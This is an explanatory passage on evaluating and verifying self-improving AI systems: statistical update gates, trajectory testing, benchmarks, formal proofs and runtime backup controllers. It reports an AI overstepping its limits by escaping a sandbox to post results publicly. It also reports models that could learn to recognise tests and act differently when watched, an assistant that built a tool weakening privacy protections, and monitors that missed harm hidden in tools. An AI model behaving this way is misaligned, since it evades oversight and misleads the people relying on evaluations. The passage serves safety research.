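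Strict significance levels also reject real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated that a change with a moderate benefit, tested on at most 512 observations, had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 5% chance at the level left for the tenth test. No valid test with so few observations could have raised that 5% chance above 15%. They also proved that if the evidence from each test can't exceed a fixed strength, the expected number of approvals over the system's life is finite, so the gate eventually stops approving changes.

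The error-controlled policy for medical software avoids this by limiting wrong approvals within a moving window, so old tests stop counting toward the limit. But a limit of 0.2 wrong approvals per 15 time steps still permits two or three over 200 steps.

### Limiting the share of bad updates

Under a lifetime error budget, one bad update among a hundred counts as a failure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. Its method, TRUST, can therefore use less strict tests after it has accepted more updates.

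In the experiments, the limit was 30% over 30 rounds. If the method divides this equally, each round gets 1%. The method then multiplies that amount by one plus the number of updates accepted so far, up to a maximum. After five approvals, the next test runs at a level of 6% instead of 1%. A language model can use the history to give promising candidates a larger share of the 30%, and the guarantee holds even if it allocates poorly.

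Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that answered questions and wrote programs. The agents could rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows, but the weights of the underlying language models stayed fixed. A "greedy" gate accepted any update that scored higher on the validation questions, and 45.59% of the updates it accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged about 5 percentage points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST.

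The final scores were much closer. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average across the six combinations of tasks and models, and the greedy gate gained 23.6. Bad updates did little lasting damage in these experiments because later updates usually made up for them. A careful gate matters more where even a temporary drop in performance can do harm, as in medical diagnosis.

Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in total across all runs. With just 200 validation questions, an update would have needed a very large gain to pass simple tests like the one above. Wu and colleagues used more efficient tests in most of their own experiments, so the comparison may understate what their approach can do.

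However, TRUST's guarantee counts an update as bad only if it is worse than the version in use by at least a set tolerance, here 10 percentage points. A long series of updates that each lost nine points would satisfy the guarantee, just as the twenty diagnostic updates satisfied the acceptability rule. Few of the updates TRUST accepted lost anything, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

### Using the same test data again

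An error budget works only if each test fairly measures the change it examines. Suppose a developer has 200 test questions and repeatedly makes random changes to a model. Each change alters a few answers, and the developer keeps it if the test score rises. The score may eventually approach 100% even if the model is no better on other questions. The questions were a fair test of the first change, but each later version depends on earlier results from the same questions.

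In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) let the developer learn only whether the gate approved a change, not its score. Each decision can therefore lead to only two next changes, one after an approval and another after a rejection. There are two possible second changes, four possible third ones and so on. Over 20 rounds, this makes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, possible changes, of which the gate will test 20.

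If the error budget covers this whole tree of possibilities, it also covers whichever path the developer takes. Dividing 0.05 equally would give each test a significance level of about 0.00000005, which hardly any update could pass. Feng and colleagues therefore let developers put more of the budget on the paths they expect to take. They also let a change that passes return its share of the budget for use in later tests. A developer who expected every change to pass could put the entire 0.05 on the first test and carry it forward after each approval, but the first failure would use it up.

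Similar versions also tend to pass or fail together, so they offer fewer separate chances of error than unrelated ones. Two of the procedures account for this, and in experiments they approved many more useful changes than dividing the budget equally did, while keeping the error rate under control.

The other methods handle reuse less completely. In the image experiment, Wu and colleagues drew a new random sample for each test, but always from the same pool of 49,968 images, so the test is valid for accuracy on that pool but not on images in general. TRUST requires stronger evidence when it may be reusing a question. When Gao and colleagues turned this correction off in one setting, 23% of the updates TRUST accepted were not improvements, compared with 10% at normal strength and none at triple strength. But they have no way to determine the right strength from the data.

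New data are the simplest solution. A widely used product generates them all the time, so its developer can test ordinary performance on recent cases. Testing dangerous abilities on new data is much harder, because experts have to write the questions and judge the answers, and the questions lose their value if they leak into the system's training.

### Systems that outgrow their test data

A growing system raises a further problem, because its flexibility increases relative to the amount of test data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a simple example. A program learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial:

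w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d xᵈ.

If the result is positive, x goes into one group, and if negative, into the other. With d = 1, the polynomial changes sign at most once, so it can't put two outer points in one group and a point between them in the other, but with d = 2 it can. In general, a polynomial of degree d can split any d + 1 points between the two groups in every possible way.

Suppose the program has 20 examples and increases d whenever that improves its score. By the time d reaches 19, it can fit all 20 examples perfectly even if someone assigned the groups by tossing a coin, so a perfect score is no evidence that it has found a real pattern.

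Mathematicians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can split into two groups in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues apply it to the set of all functions a system could reach by following its rule for modifying itself. They prove that the system is guaranteed to be able to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Learning here means getting as close as desired to the best function in the set, with as high a probability as desired.

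Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A frozen network computes one function and can't adapt, but a system that can move between infinitely many frozen networks may be able to fit any data. Similarly, the growth rule by Mitchell and colleagues doesn't limit the network's final capacity, because it allows any number of rounds.

Under the theorem, unlimited growth removes the guarantee that a good score on a finite sample will carry over to new data. An unlimited system may still perform well, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case theory predicts.

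Their remedy consists of two gates. The capacity gate accepts a change only if the new version stays within a collection of functions, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate also requires the measured error to fall by enough:

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ), with ε roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of validation examples, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth making. With probability 1 − δ, the measured error of every function in the collection is within ε of its true error. The old version's measured error may be too high by ε and the new version's too low by ε, so if the measured error falls by 2ε + τ, the true error must fall by at least τ.

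This also solves the problem of repeated testing. The bound covers every function in the collection at once, so the system can use the same validation data for any number of changes. The collection, the cap and the thresholds must be fixed before anyone looks at those data. The number of approved changes is also limited. If the error starts at 30%, the best function in the collection has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gates can approve at most ten changes.

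The gates require a lot of data. With K = 100, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.032 (leaving out a constant factor), so the measured error must fall by 6.4 percentage points plus τ. If a low-rank adapter with 131,072 parameters had a VC dimension of about the same size, a developer would need about 1.3 billion validation examples to bring ε down to 0.01. A company could therefore only approximate the two-gate rule for a modern language model.

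The proof also assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, and that the training and validation data are separate. It covers only one kind of modification at a time. A system that changes its network, tools and training method together needs a single cap on everything the combination could produce, and Wang and colleagues say that finding a workable way to calculate one is an open problem.

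The system must also be unable to weaken the gates. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a gate the system can edit is another thing for it to optimise. They suggest keeping the gate outside the system, for example in a separate approval service or a monitor that the system can't alter. Wu and colleagues likewise put the evaluator, the test data and the record of spent budget in a protected layer.

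The 2026 paper also includes a small experiment on whether a model can become less reliable without a clear change in its ordinary scores. One classifier stopped training at a set limit and another continued well past it. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. The second also improved about 12% less when the researchers gave both the same corrections. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty in each gap was larger than the difference between them. The experiment also didn't test growth, because both classifiers had the same fixed structure.

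### Changing data and unmeasured harms

If users start asking for different things, a validation set from last year may no longer predict how an update will perform. Wu and colleagues point out that a new error budget for each period doesn't solve this, because the data in each period still have to represent the system's actual use. Renewing the budget also weakens the overall guarantee. A company that allowed itself a new 5% risk every quarter could again face a 64% chance of at least one false approval after five years.

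An update can change the data. Feng notes that doctors may come to trust or distrust a program and then make different decisions, which changes the outcomes it later learns from. The gate would then test the next update on cases that earlier updates helped shape.

Even with perfect data, a gate controls only what its score includes. Most of these methods use averages, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose an update raises the score by 0.01 on 99.9% of requests and lowers it by 1 on the rest, where the updated system gives dangerously wrong advice. The average rises by about 0.009, so with enough data the gate approves the update as a real improvement. At a million requests a day, the system would give dangerous advice 1,000 times daily.

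Refusals can weaken in the same way, as they did in the versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Cao and colleagues trained on programming tasks. A gate that scored only programming ability would have approved those versions. Developers can also measure the refusal rate, give it its own margin, and compare it with the original version's rate every time.

These gates check for losses in ability, so they also miss some of the most serious risks, which come from gains. A system that gets better at everything, including writing malware, would pass them all. To prevent this, developers would have to count a higher score on malware writing as worse, and do the same for every other ability that worries them.

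Rare failures are hard to check for because of the amount of testing required. To be about 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 requests, evaluators need about 30,000 test requests with no failures. After the next update, they would need to run them all again.

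## How can a system be tested for what it may become?

If evaluators can't repeat every test after every update, they could instead study how the system tends to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating its behavioural trajectory, the path its capabilities and tendencies take as it learns in use. An ordinary evaluation measures one point on this path. Under their proposal, evaluators would let copies of the system learn in controlled conditions, test them repeatedly while they learn, and use the records to predict how deployed copies will develop.

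### Profiles, maps and forecasts

A learning system's internal state includes its weights, structure and memories. It can contain billions of numbers, and most of them are little help in understanding behaviour individually. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore summarise the state in a behavioural profile, a much shorter list of scores. Some scores measure capabilities, or what the system can do, such as how much it could help with chemical synthesis. Others measure propensities, or what it tends to do in given conditions, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers describe people by fairly stable traits rather than by their genes and life histories.

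A profile leaves out the system's tools and permissions, as well as particular facts it has learned, such as a customer's password. Two copies with the same profile can therefore pose different risks if only one can make payments.

The proposal aims to map the profiles the system can reach and estimate how likely each one is, both in ordinary use and when someone is trying to corrupt the system. It also aims to forecast which profile a particular deployed copy is heading toward. For example, the map might show that 2% of copies that spend a year with security researchers become able to write working malware, while a forecast might give one company's copy a 30% chance of gaining that ability by March.

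### A test run

Suppose evaluators want to test a coding assistant that learns separately from each customer. They make 200 copies and put each in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect real users. Each copy works through 60 sessions with a simulated customer, another language model playing, say, a student or a bank's programmer. The simulated customers have to react to the assistant's answers, because real ones do, and an assistant that refuses less will attract different requests. Evaluators also script some sequences of requests, including attacks. If the assistant can choose its own tasks, they let some copies do so.

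After every ten sessions, the evaluators switch learning off and measure each copy's profile. Each copy is scheduled for seven tests, including one at the start, for a total of 1,400. If each test includes the 288 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used, the evaluators must judge 403,200 answers to measure refusals alone.

Testing less often would take less work but could hide temporary problems. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, identified a "stability gap", in which a network loses performance on old tasks while learning a new one and then recovers some of it. Tests at the end of each task miss the worst of this loss, which people using the system in the meantime would experience.

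The evaluators then train a forecasting model on the records. Each example consists of a copy's state at one test, its interactions up to the next test, and the profile measured there. With six intervals per copy, the 200 copies provide 1,200 examples. It makes sense to split the examples by copy, training on 160 copies and checking the forecasts on the other 40, because records from the same copy resemble one another. The forecast probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 10% of the copies given a 10% chance of crossing some limit do cross it. Once the product is in service, the developer can use the model to identify copies at risk before their behaviour becomes unacceptable.

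Forecasters of this kind hardly exist yet. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained models to read one record of another model's reasoning and predict how likely that model was to give the same answer again, or how its answer would change if part of the question were missing. Their forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same records, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. But they predict the answers of a fixed model, not the effects of further learning. They also worked well only when trained from a copy of that model's weights, so a forecaster for a changing model might need regular retraining.

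### When the structure can grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues include a system's architecture in its state, so their definitions already cover systems that add parameters or modules. The test run would still have to change in several ways.

When testers switch learning off, they must also stop the growth rule and the running averages that trigger it. Otherwise the test questions could cause the network to add a neuron. Runs with learning on must be long enough for growth to happen. If a network typically gains its first module after 80 sessions, a 60-session run will usually end before the network grows.

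Since a function-preserving insertion doesn't change the system's outputs at first, evaluators need to test again after the new part has had some training. They can also copy the system before and after the insertion, train both copies briefly on a dangerous task, and compare how quickly they learn.

The forecaster also needs a different kind of input, because a program designed to read 10,000 weights can't directly read a network that has grown to 12,000. Evaluators could instead give it a fixed-length summary, such as the number of modules, their sizes, the share of requests each one handles, and the system's answers to a standard set of questions.

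Even a good summary may not reveal what a future module will do. *SoftModel* reports that, in the small simulated worlds it tested, the value of new capacity could not be observed before the system adopted it. Its growth rule therefore adds parts to a working copy and uses later tests to decide whether to keep them. If the same is true of dangerous abilities, evaluators will have to try each addition on a copy rather than rely on a forecast.

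### Sensitivity to small differences

Forecasting assumes that similar copies with similar experiences will develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system they don't. Suppose two copies differ by one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap doubles every session. After n sessions it is

0.000001 × 2ⁿ.

The gap is about 0.001 after ten sessions, which few tests could detect. It reaches 0.52 after nineteen sessions and 1.05 after twenty, which is more than the whole scale. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions, because the gap doubles each session and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

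Nobody knows whether deployed systems would behave like this. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, slightly changed one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce clearly different networks. Later changes had much less effect. Networks that had already been through general training were orders of magnitude more stable, although more of that training sometimes made language models less stable. The distance between the copies' weights didn't grow exponentially, so the doubling example is more extreme than what they observed.

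Predictability also depends on training settings. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measured exponential divergence in small networks and found that its onset depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A developer might therefore be able to choose settings that keep a product predictable.

Growth also makes a system sensitive to small differences, even if those differences don't keep doubling. If a network adds a module when some signal passes 0.5, a copy at 0.501 gains the module and a copy at 0.499 doesn't, so the two have different structures from then on.

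Sensitivity to small differences is a bigger problem for predicting what one copy of a system will become than for estimating the range of outcomes across many copies. Evaluators may be able to estimate that about 2% of copies will go wrong, for example, even if they can't predict which ones.

### Several possible end states

Maps have a different weakness, which is that a system may settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour depending on its early experience. Mathematicians call these patterns attractors. As an invented example, let x be the share of borderline requests that an assistant grants, and suppose that each session changes it to

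3x² − 2x³.

An assistant that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20, and eventually grants almost nothing, while one that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, and eventually grants almost everything. If evaluators run a thousand copies that all start between 0.1 and 0.4, every one becomes stricter, and another thousand from the same range would give the same reassuring result. But if a customer's unusual first week pushed the assistant to 0.6, it would eventually grant almost everything.

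Random sampling would help, since 3,000 sampled customer histories without a bad outcome would suggest a rate below one in 1,000. But simulated customers aren't a random sample of real ones, and an attacker will look for the histories that the sample missed. Test runs can reveal a bad end state but can't prove that none exists.

Limited real use can reveal some of what a simulation leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During restricted use inside the company, the model was instructed to post results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them on a public website. Earlier tests had missed this kind of behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole work sessions and then restored limited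 access.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, under which copies given the same experiences converge wherever they started. If the gap between two copies halved every session, a gap of 0.5 would fall below one millionth after nineteen sessions. However, the effects of early sessions would fade too, so the system would forget much of what it had learned from them. Other options are to limit how much experience a system accumulates, or to pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

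### What current benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for learning systems now cover parts of this procedure. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether language-model systems get better at a job with experience. Its six domains include software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and earns more points for using fewer exploratory queries. The database changes partway through, so some of what the system has learned becomes outdated.

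Each system also attempts the same problems without any memory of earlier ones. The benchmark then calculates

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The 12 systems tested combined five models with various kinds of memory. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the input, had an average gain of 25.4%. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history gave a gain of 20.1% and cost $18, while ACE, a dedicated memory system, gave 8.6% and cost $63. Newer models may do better. The benchmark measures only skill, and none of the systems changed its weights.

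Li, Mao and colleagues did change weights in *Continual Drive* (November 2026). They used two planners, which are programs that choose a car's path from the positions of the objects around it. They updated each planner on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group at a time, and then let it drive in a simulator. The main experiment had 24 runs, one for each combination of two planners, four training methods and three settings (one order of the groups with two random seeds, and the reverse order). No run produced a planner measurably better than the one it started from.

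The table gives the final driving scores for one of them, Diffusion Planner, which started at 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Replay" mixes in stored examples from earlier groups, and "projection" restricts updates to directions that matter less for earlier groups.

| Training method | Main order | Same order, second seed | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
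| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 |

The adapters added less than 1% to the planner's parameters and left the original weights frozen, yet in the main order of updates they did more damage than retraining all the weights. Almost all of the damage came from the update on the "stationary" group of scenes, which was last in that order. When this group came earlier, the next update largely repaired the damage. An evaluator who tested only the final version in the reverse order would have thought the adapters fairly harmless.

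The results also depended on what was measured. After half of the 12 runs, the other planner, PlanTF, planned paths closer to those of human drivers, but its simulated driving got worse in all 12. Averages hid changes in individual scenes. Between learning a group and finishing the run, the PlanTF versions began to fail 116 tests they had passed and to pass 117 they had failed.

ContinualDrive partly measures safety, because a planner passes a scene only if it causes no collision and stays in the drivable area, among other conditions. Diffusion Planner passed 48 of 56 scenes at first and 22 after training with adapters in the main order. But the benchmark doesn't test for new dangerous abilities, and the developers make the updates offline, so the cars don't learn on the road.

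A third benchmark, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), is entirely about safety. It gave a personal assistant access to a fictional person's email, health records and finances. The assistant could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not its weights. In each sequence, it learned from five ordinary tasks, then took five safety tests with learning switched off. A copy that had never learned took the same tests. In one failure, the assistant had written itself a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default.

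The learning assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and their twins failed none. But Das and colleagues had searched for tests that the assistant would fail and its twin would pass, so these figures don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. Across all attempts in the search, the learning assistants failed 32% of the time and the twins 24%. This comparison is less one-sided, though these attempts also came from a search for failures.

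Related work also focuses on memory. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that safety fell substantially when misleading material built up in agents' memories over many rounds. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents before and after they gathered experience from harmless tasks, with the underlying model fixed. None of these safety benchmarks tests a network that adds parameters.

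In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on what happens after a repair. A system may already have copied a harmful memory into a summary or a tool by the time someone deletes it. They argue that evaluators should let the system resume learning after a repair and check whether the problem comes back.

### Objections to the proposal

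Critics might say that any general-purpose learning system will be chaotic or have several end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that only experiments can settle this. That is reasonable, and the stability of trained networks gives some hope. But by their own argument, experiments can reveal chaos or multiple end states more easily than rule them out.

Another objection is that existing safeguards, such as filters on a system's output, are enough. The reply is that filters may miss new abilities or detect them too late. SEABench's results support a middle position. A monitor that read the assistant's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe cases. It caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the fault could lie in a tool the assistant had made, because the reasoning could look harmless while the tool caused the harm.

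Developers already attack their models and fine-tune them before release to see what they might do. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that the proposal adds to these tests, which ignore the particular experiences a system will have in use. The driving results support their argument, since the planner's score was very different when the same seven groups of scenes came in a different order.

Finally, evaluators could test the system after every learning step, as researchers do with simpler systems. This seems impractical for a million general-purpose assistants that each learn from a different user, but more feasible for a single central model such as Cursor's Composer, which its developer already tests before each release. For a central model, trajectory tests would supplement the testing of every version.

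Another objection is that users already build agents too varied to test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that trajectory testing is part of what such agents need. This reply is weaker because, though it may be true, it adds to the testing burden.

### Learning from the tests

A system that learns from everything it does may also learn from being tested. Chan (2025) warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that models might adapt to evaluations if developers run the same ones continually, especially when the tests give implicit feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of tests and behave more cautiously in response. Its scores would then stay good while its ordinary behaviour got worse.

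The simplest precaution is to test a copy and delete it afterwards, so that nothing from the test can reach the version in service. Where that isn't possible, evaluators can switch off learning and withhold the results from the system. Das and colleagues told their assistant whether it had completed its learning tasks but never showed it a safety score. Developers must also keep test conversations out of the logs they later use for training.

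These precautions don't stop a system from learning elsewhere what tests look like. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real requests, and they can keep changing the questions. For new questions, Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay the same when they should. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the same traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws change. Such tests need no list of correct answers, so a program could keep generating new tests. The method can't detect a system that is consistently wrong, and Chan notes that researchers had not yet applied it to continual learning.

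### Leaving a margin for later improvement

A system can pass a test today and become dangerous before the next one. Under their safety plans, developers often look for a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and stop when they find it. This works only if the system takes longer to get from the weaker ability to the dangerous one than the developer takes to notice and respond.

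A simple way to set the margin is

alarm level = limit − v(T + d) − e,

where v is the fastest expected improvement, T is the time between tests, d is the delay before the developer can act on a result, and e is the possible measurement error. Suppose a system must never succeed at more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. It improves by at most 5 percentage points a week, the tests take place every four weeks, acting on a result takes one week, and a score may be 4 points too low. The alarm level is then 50 − 5 × 5 − 4, or 21%. With weekly tests, it would be 36%, so more frequent testing lets the developer keep a more capable system in use.

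The margin must be larger if improvement speeds up. If the success rate doubles every three weeks, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/3), or about 3.2, in five weeks. The true rate must therefore be below 16% at the time of the test, and the measured rate below 12%. A new module can also cause a sudden jump in the success rate. In the first example, allowing for a jump of 15 points would lower the alarm level from 21% to 6%. Testing each module on a copy of the system before attaching it would make this allowance unnecessary, as long as the copy gets the same training that the module will receive in service.

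A system can regain an ability it seems to have lost faster than it can learn a new one. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks. Networks with no protection against forgetting often scored close to chance on the earlier tasks. After training on five examples from an old task, they recovered much of their accuracy and came close to that of networks that had practised on stored examples throughout. They improved much less on tasks they had never learned, so they must have kept something from the earlier training.

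The experiment did not test methods that add parameters. But a network that keeps its old columns frozen retains all its old abilities, and may need only a routing change to use them again. Evaluators can account for this by training a spare copy on a few examples of the dangerous task before each test, then comparing the copy's score with the alarm level. For everything else, the margin depends on v, which evaluators can estimate only from the copies they have observed.

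## Can a safety property be proved to survive a change?

Testing checks only the inputs that evaluators try. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a network has some property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no evaluator would think of.

Suppose the small network y = 2·relu(x) controls how far a valve opens. The sensor reading x is always between 0 and 3, and the valve is safe as long as y never exceeds 9. Since relu(x) is at most 3, y is at most 6, which proves that the valve is safe.

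For a larger network, a program called a verifier can do the same calculation layer by layer. It works out the lowest and highest value each neuron can produce, then uses those ranges as the inputs to the next layer. This method, called interval bound propagation, gives a final range that always contains every possible output but can be much too wide. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always zero, but the method gives a range from −3 to 3 because it treats the two terms as unrelated. These errors build up over many layers, so a verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

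The proof for the valve depends on the network's weights and structure. If training changes the weight from 2 to 4, y can reach 12. If the network gains a neuron that contributes v·relu(3x), y can rise by up to 9v, which the original calculation didn't include. A function-preserving insertion starts v at zero, so the old bound holds until training changes v.

### Reusing an old proof

Verifiers often split a problem into cases. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the network is easier to analyse once the verifier assumes one or the other. The verifier splits on one neuron after another until it can settle every case, which produces a tree of cases. Splitting on twenty neurons could produce over a million cases, so it helps to know which splits are useful.

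*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that checks an updated network by reusing the tree of case splits from the old one, adjusted according to how useful each split was. The verifier still has to check the cases with the new weights, so reusing the tree saves time but doesn't establish that the property still holds. The method covers only networks with the same architecture. If a network gained a neuron, the old splits would still cover every possibility, but the verifier might also have to split many of the old cases on the new neuron.

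A verifier can also record combinations of cases that it has ruled out. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which the verifier can safely reuse these records, but only when the network stays the same and the question about it changes.

Methods that analyse the difference between two closely related networks may be better suited to growth. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses this family of approaches. If the old weights are frozen, the enlarged valve network differs from the old one only by v·relu(3x), which is at most 9v. The old maximum was 6 and the limit is 9, so the new network is safe if v is at most 1/3. This check doesn't require analysing the old neuron again. It is harder in a deep network, because the new neuron's output passes through later layers before it affects the result.

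Engineers can also decide in advance how each kind of change will alter the proof. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a library of updates that change a model of a controlled system and its safety proof together. One update adds random disturbances to the equations, adjusts the conditions under which the controller may act, and modifies the proof to match. These models are written equations rather than neural networks. The same principle could apply to a growing network if its growth rule allowed only additions with a known way to extend the proof.

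### A region of safe weights

Before any update, a developer can also work out which weights would be safe. If the valve network is y = w·relu(x), its output stays within the limit for any w up to 3. If training produces a weight of 3.4, the program sets it to 3, so training can use any data, even data from an attacker, without pushing the output past the limit.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks with many weights. It gives each weight a lower and an upper limit, which together form a box with one dimension per weight. Interval bounds can check the whole box at once, using no more computation than four ordinary runs of the network. An algorithm widens the box as far as it can while the property still holds. After that, making an update safe only requires moving any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit.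 If the network has to preserve several earlier tasks, the weights must stay where the boxes for those tasks overlap.

The experiments used accuracy on an earlier task as the property, so the guarantee covers average performance and depends on the sample of examples used. With 10,000 held-out examples, the worst accuracy calculated for the box must be about 1.2 percentage points above the required level to give 95% confidence that the true accuracy meets it.

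When a network learned handwritten digits two at a time, the method was competitive with standard ways of preventing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. But a large box can still leave little room for useful learning. In one test, a network confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to choose which weights should be free to move, average accuracy rose to 73%, though results varied a lot between runs. Interval bounds also become looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change.

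A new weight adds a dimension to the box. With the extra neuron, the valve network's output stays within the limit if

3w + 9v ≤ 9, or w + 3v ≤ 3.

The old region covers only the case v = 0 and sets no limit on v. If w is already 3, any positive v breaks the guarantee. A new box could allow w up to 2.5 and v up to 1/6, which lowers the limit on w to make room for the new neuron. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define their region for a fixed number of weights, so a developer would have to calculate a new region after every insertion and before the new part starts training.

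Low-rank adapters can avoid this problem. An adapter replaces a table W with W + BA, which has the same shape, so the box for W still applies. A program can check every entry of W + BA against the old limits and scale BA down if any entry is outside them. This shortcut isn't available for a new neuron or expert.

### Repairing a certificate

For a machine that moves, safety usually means never entering certain states, such as a collision. Engineers can prove this with a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

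- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in which the system can start.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(next state) ≤ λB(x) for every state that isn't unsafe, where λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1.

The system starts with B at zero or below. By the third condition, B can't become positive at any later step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a robot starts between 0 and 2 metres along a track, and everything from 10 metres onwards is unsafe. At each step, its controller moves it from x to 0.5x + 2. The function B(x) = x − 5 is a barrier certificate with λ = 0.5. B(x) is at most −3 at the start and at least 5 in the unsafe area. After a step, its value is 0.5x − 3, which is less than 0.5B(x) = 0.5x − 2.5.

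Now someone leaves a crate between 3 and 3.5 metres. B is negative there, so the certificate no longer meets the second condition. The controller is also unsafe, because a robot at 2 metres would move to 3. Changing the rule to 0.5x + 1 keeps the robot at or below 2 metres, and B(x) = x − 2.5 proves that it never reaches the crate.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of repair when both the controller and the certificate are neural networks. When the set of unsafe states changes after deployment, a program repairs the system. The controller doesn't change on its own.

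The program draws a box around the new obstacle and keeps the original controller and certificate everywhere outside the box. Inside, it first reuses an existing certificate and recalculates only its last layer. If that fails, it also adjusts the local controller. As a last resort, it retrains both for that box. It checks the conditions on a grid of points, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. Finally, it checks that the system can't become unsafe while crossing the edge of the box.

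The researchers tested this on four simulated systems and added five obstacles to each. Two of the systems were benchmark control problems called B1 and B2, and the others were a pendulum and a car that has to climb a hill. The repair succeeded every time. The table gives the time in seconds for some of the obstacles.

| System | Retraining everything, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
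|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | Failed within two hours | 932 | 86 |

Full retraining failed for every obstacle after the first. Repair was on average 17.3 times as fast where retraining worked, but that average comes from only three cases. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the original ones. For the car and the pendulum, repair failed when the box was 40% smaller than the default and required local retraining when it was 40% larger.

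A repaired system resembles a network that gains a module while its old parts stay frozen. The system's position determines which controller acts, so the old proof still covers everything outside the box. If a controller changed its own weights everywhere, engineers would have to recheck the third condition for every state. The proof also requires a correct model of how the system moves and accurate obstacle detection.

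### A simple controller behind the learner

Engineers can use runtime assurance, which pairs an unverified learning system with a simpler, verified backup controller. Software or hardware monitors the machine and switches control to the backup before the machine becomes unsafe.

Suppose a neural network that keeps learning drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres, so the backup must take over at least 50 metres before an obstacle. A full proof would also allow for the network accelerating the car during that half-second. The calculation uses the car's speed, brakes and delay but none of the network's weights, so it would still hold if the network gained a million neurons.

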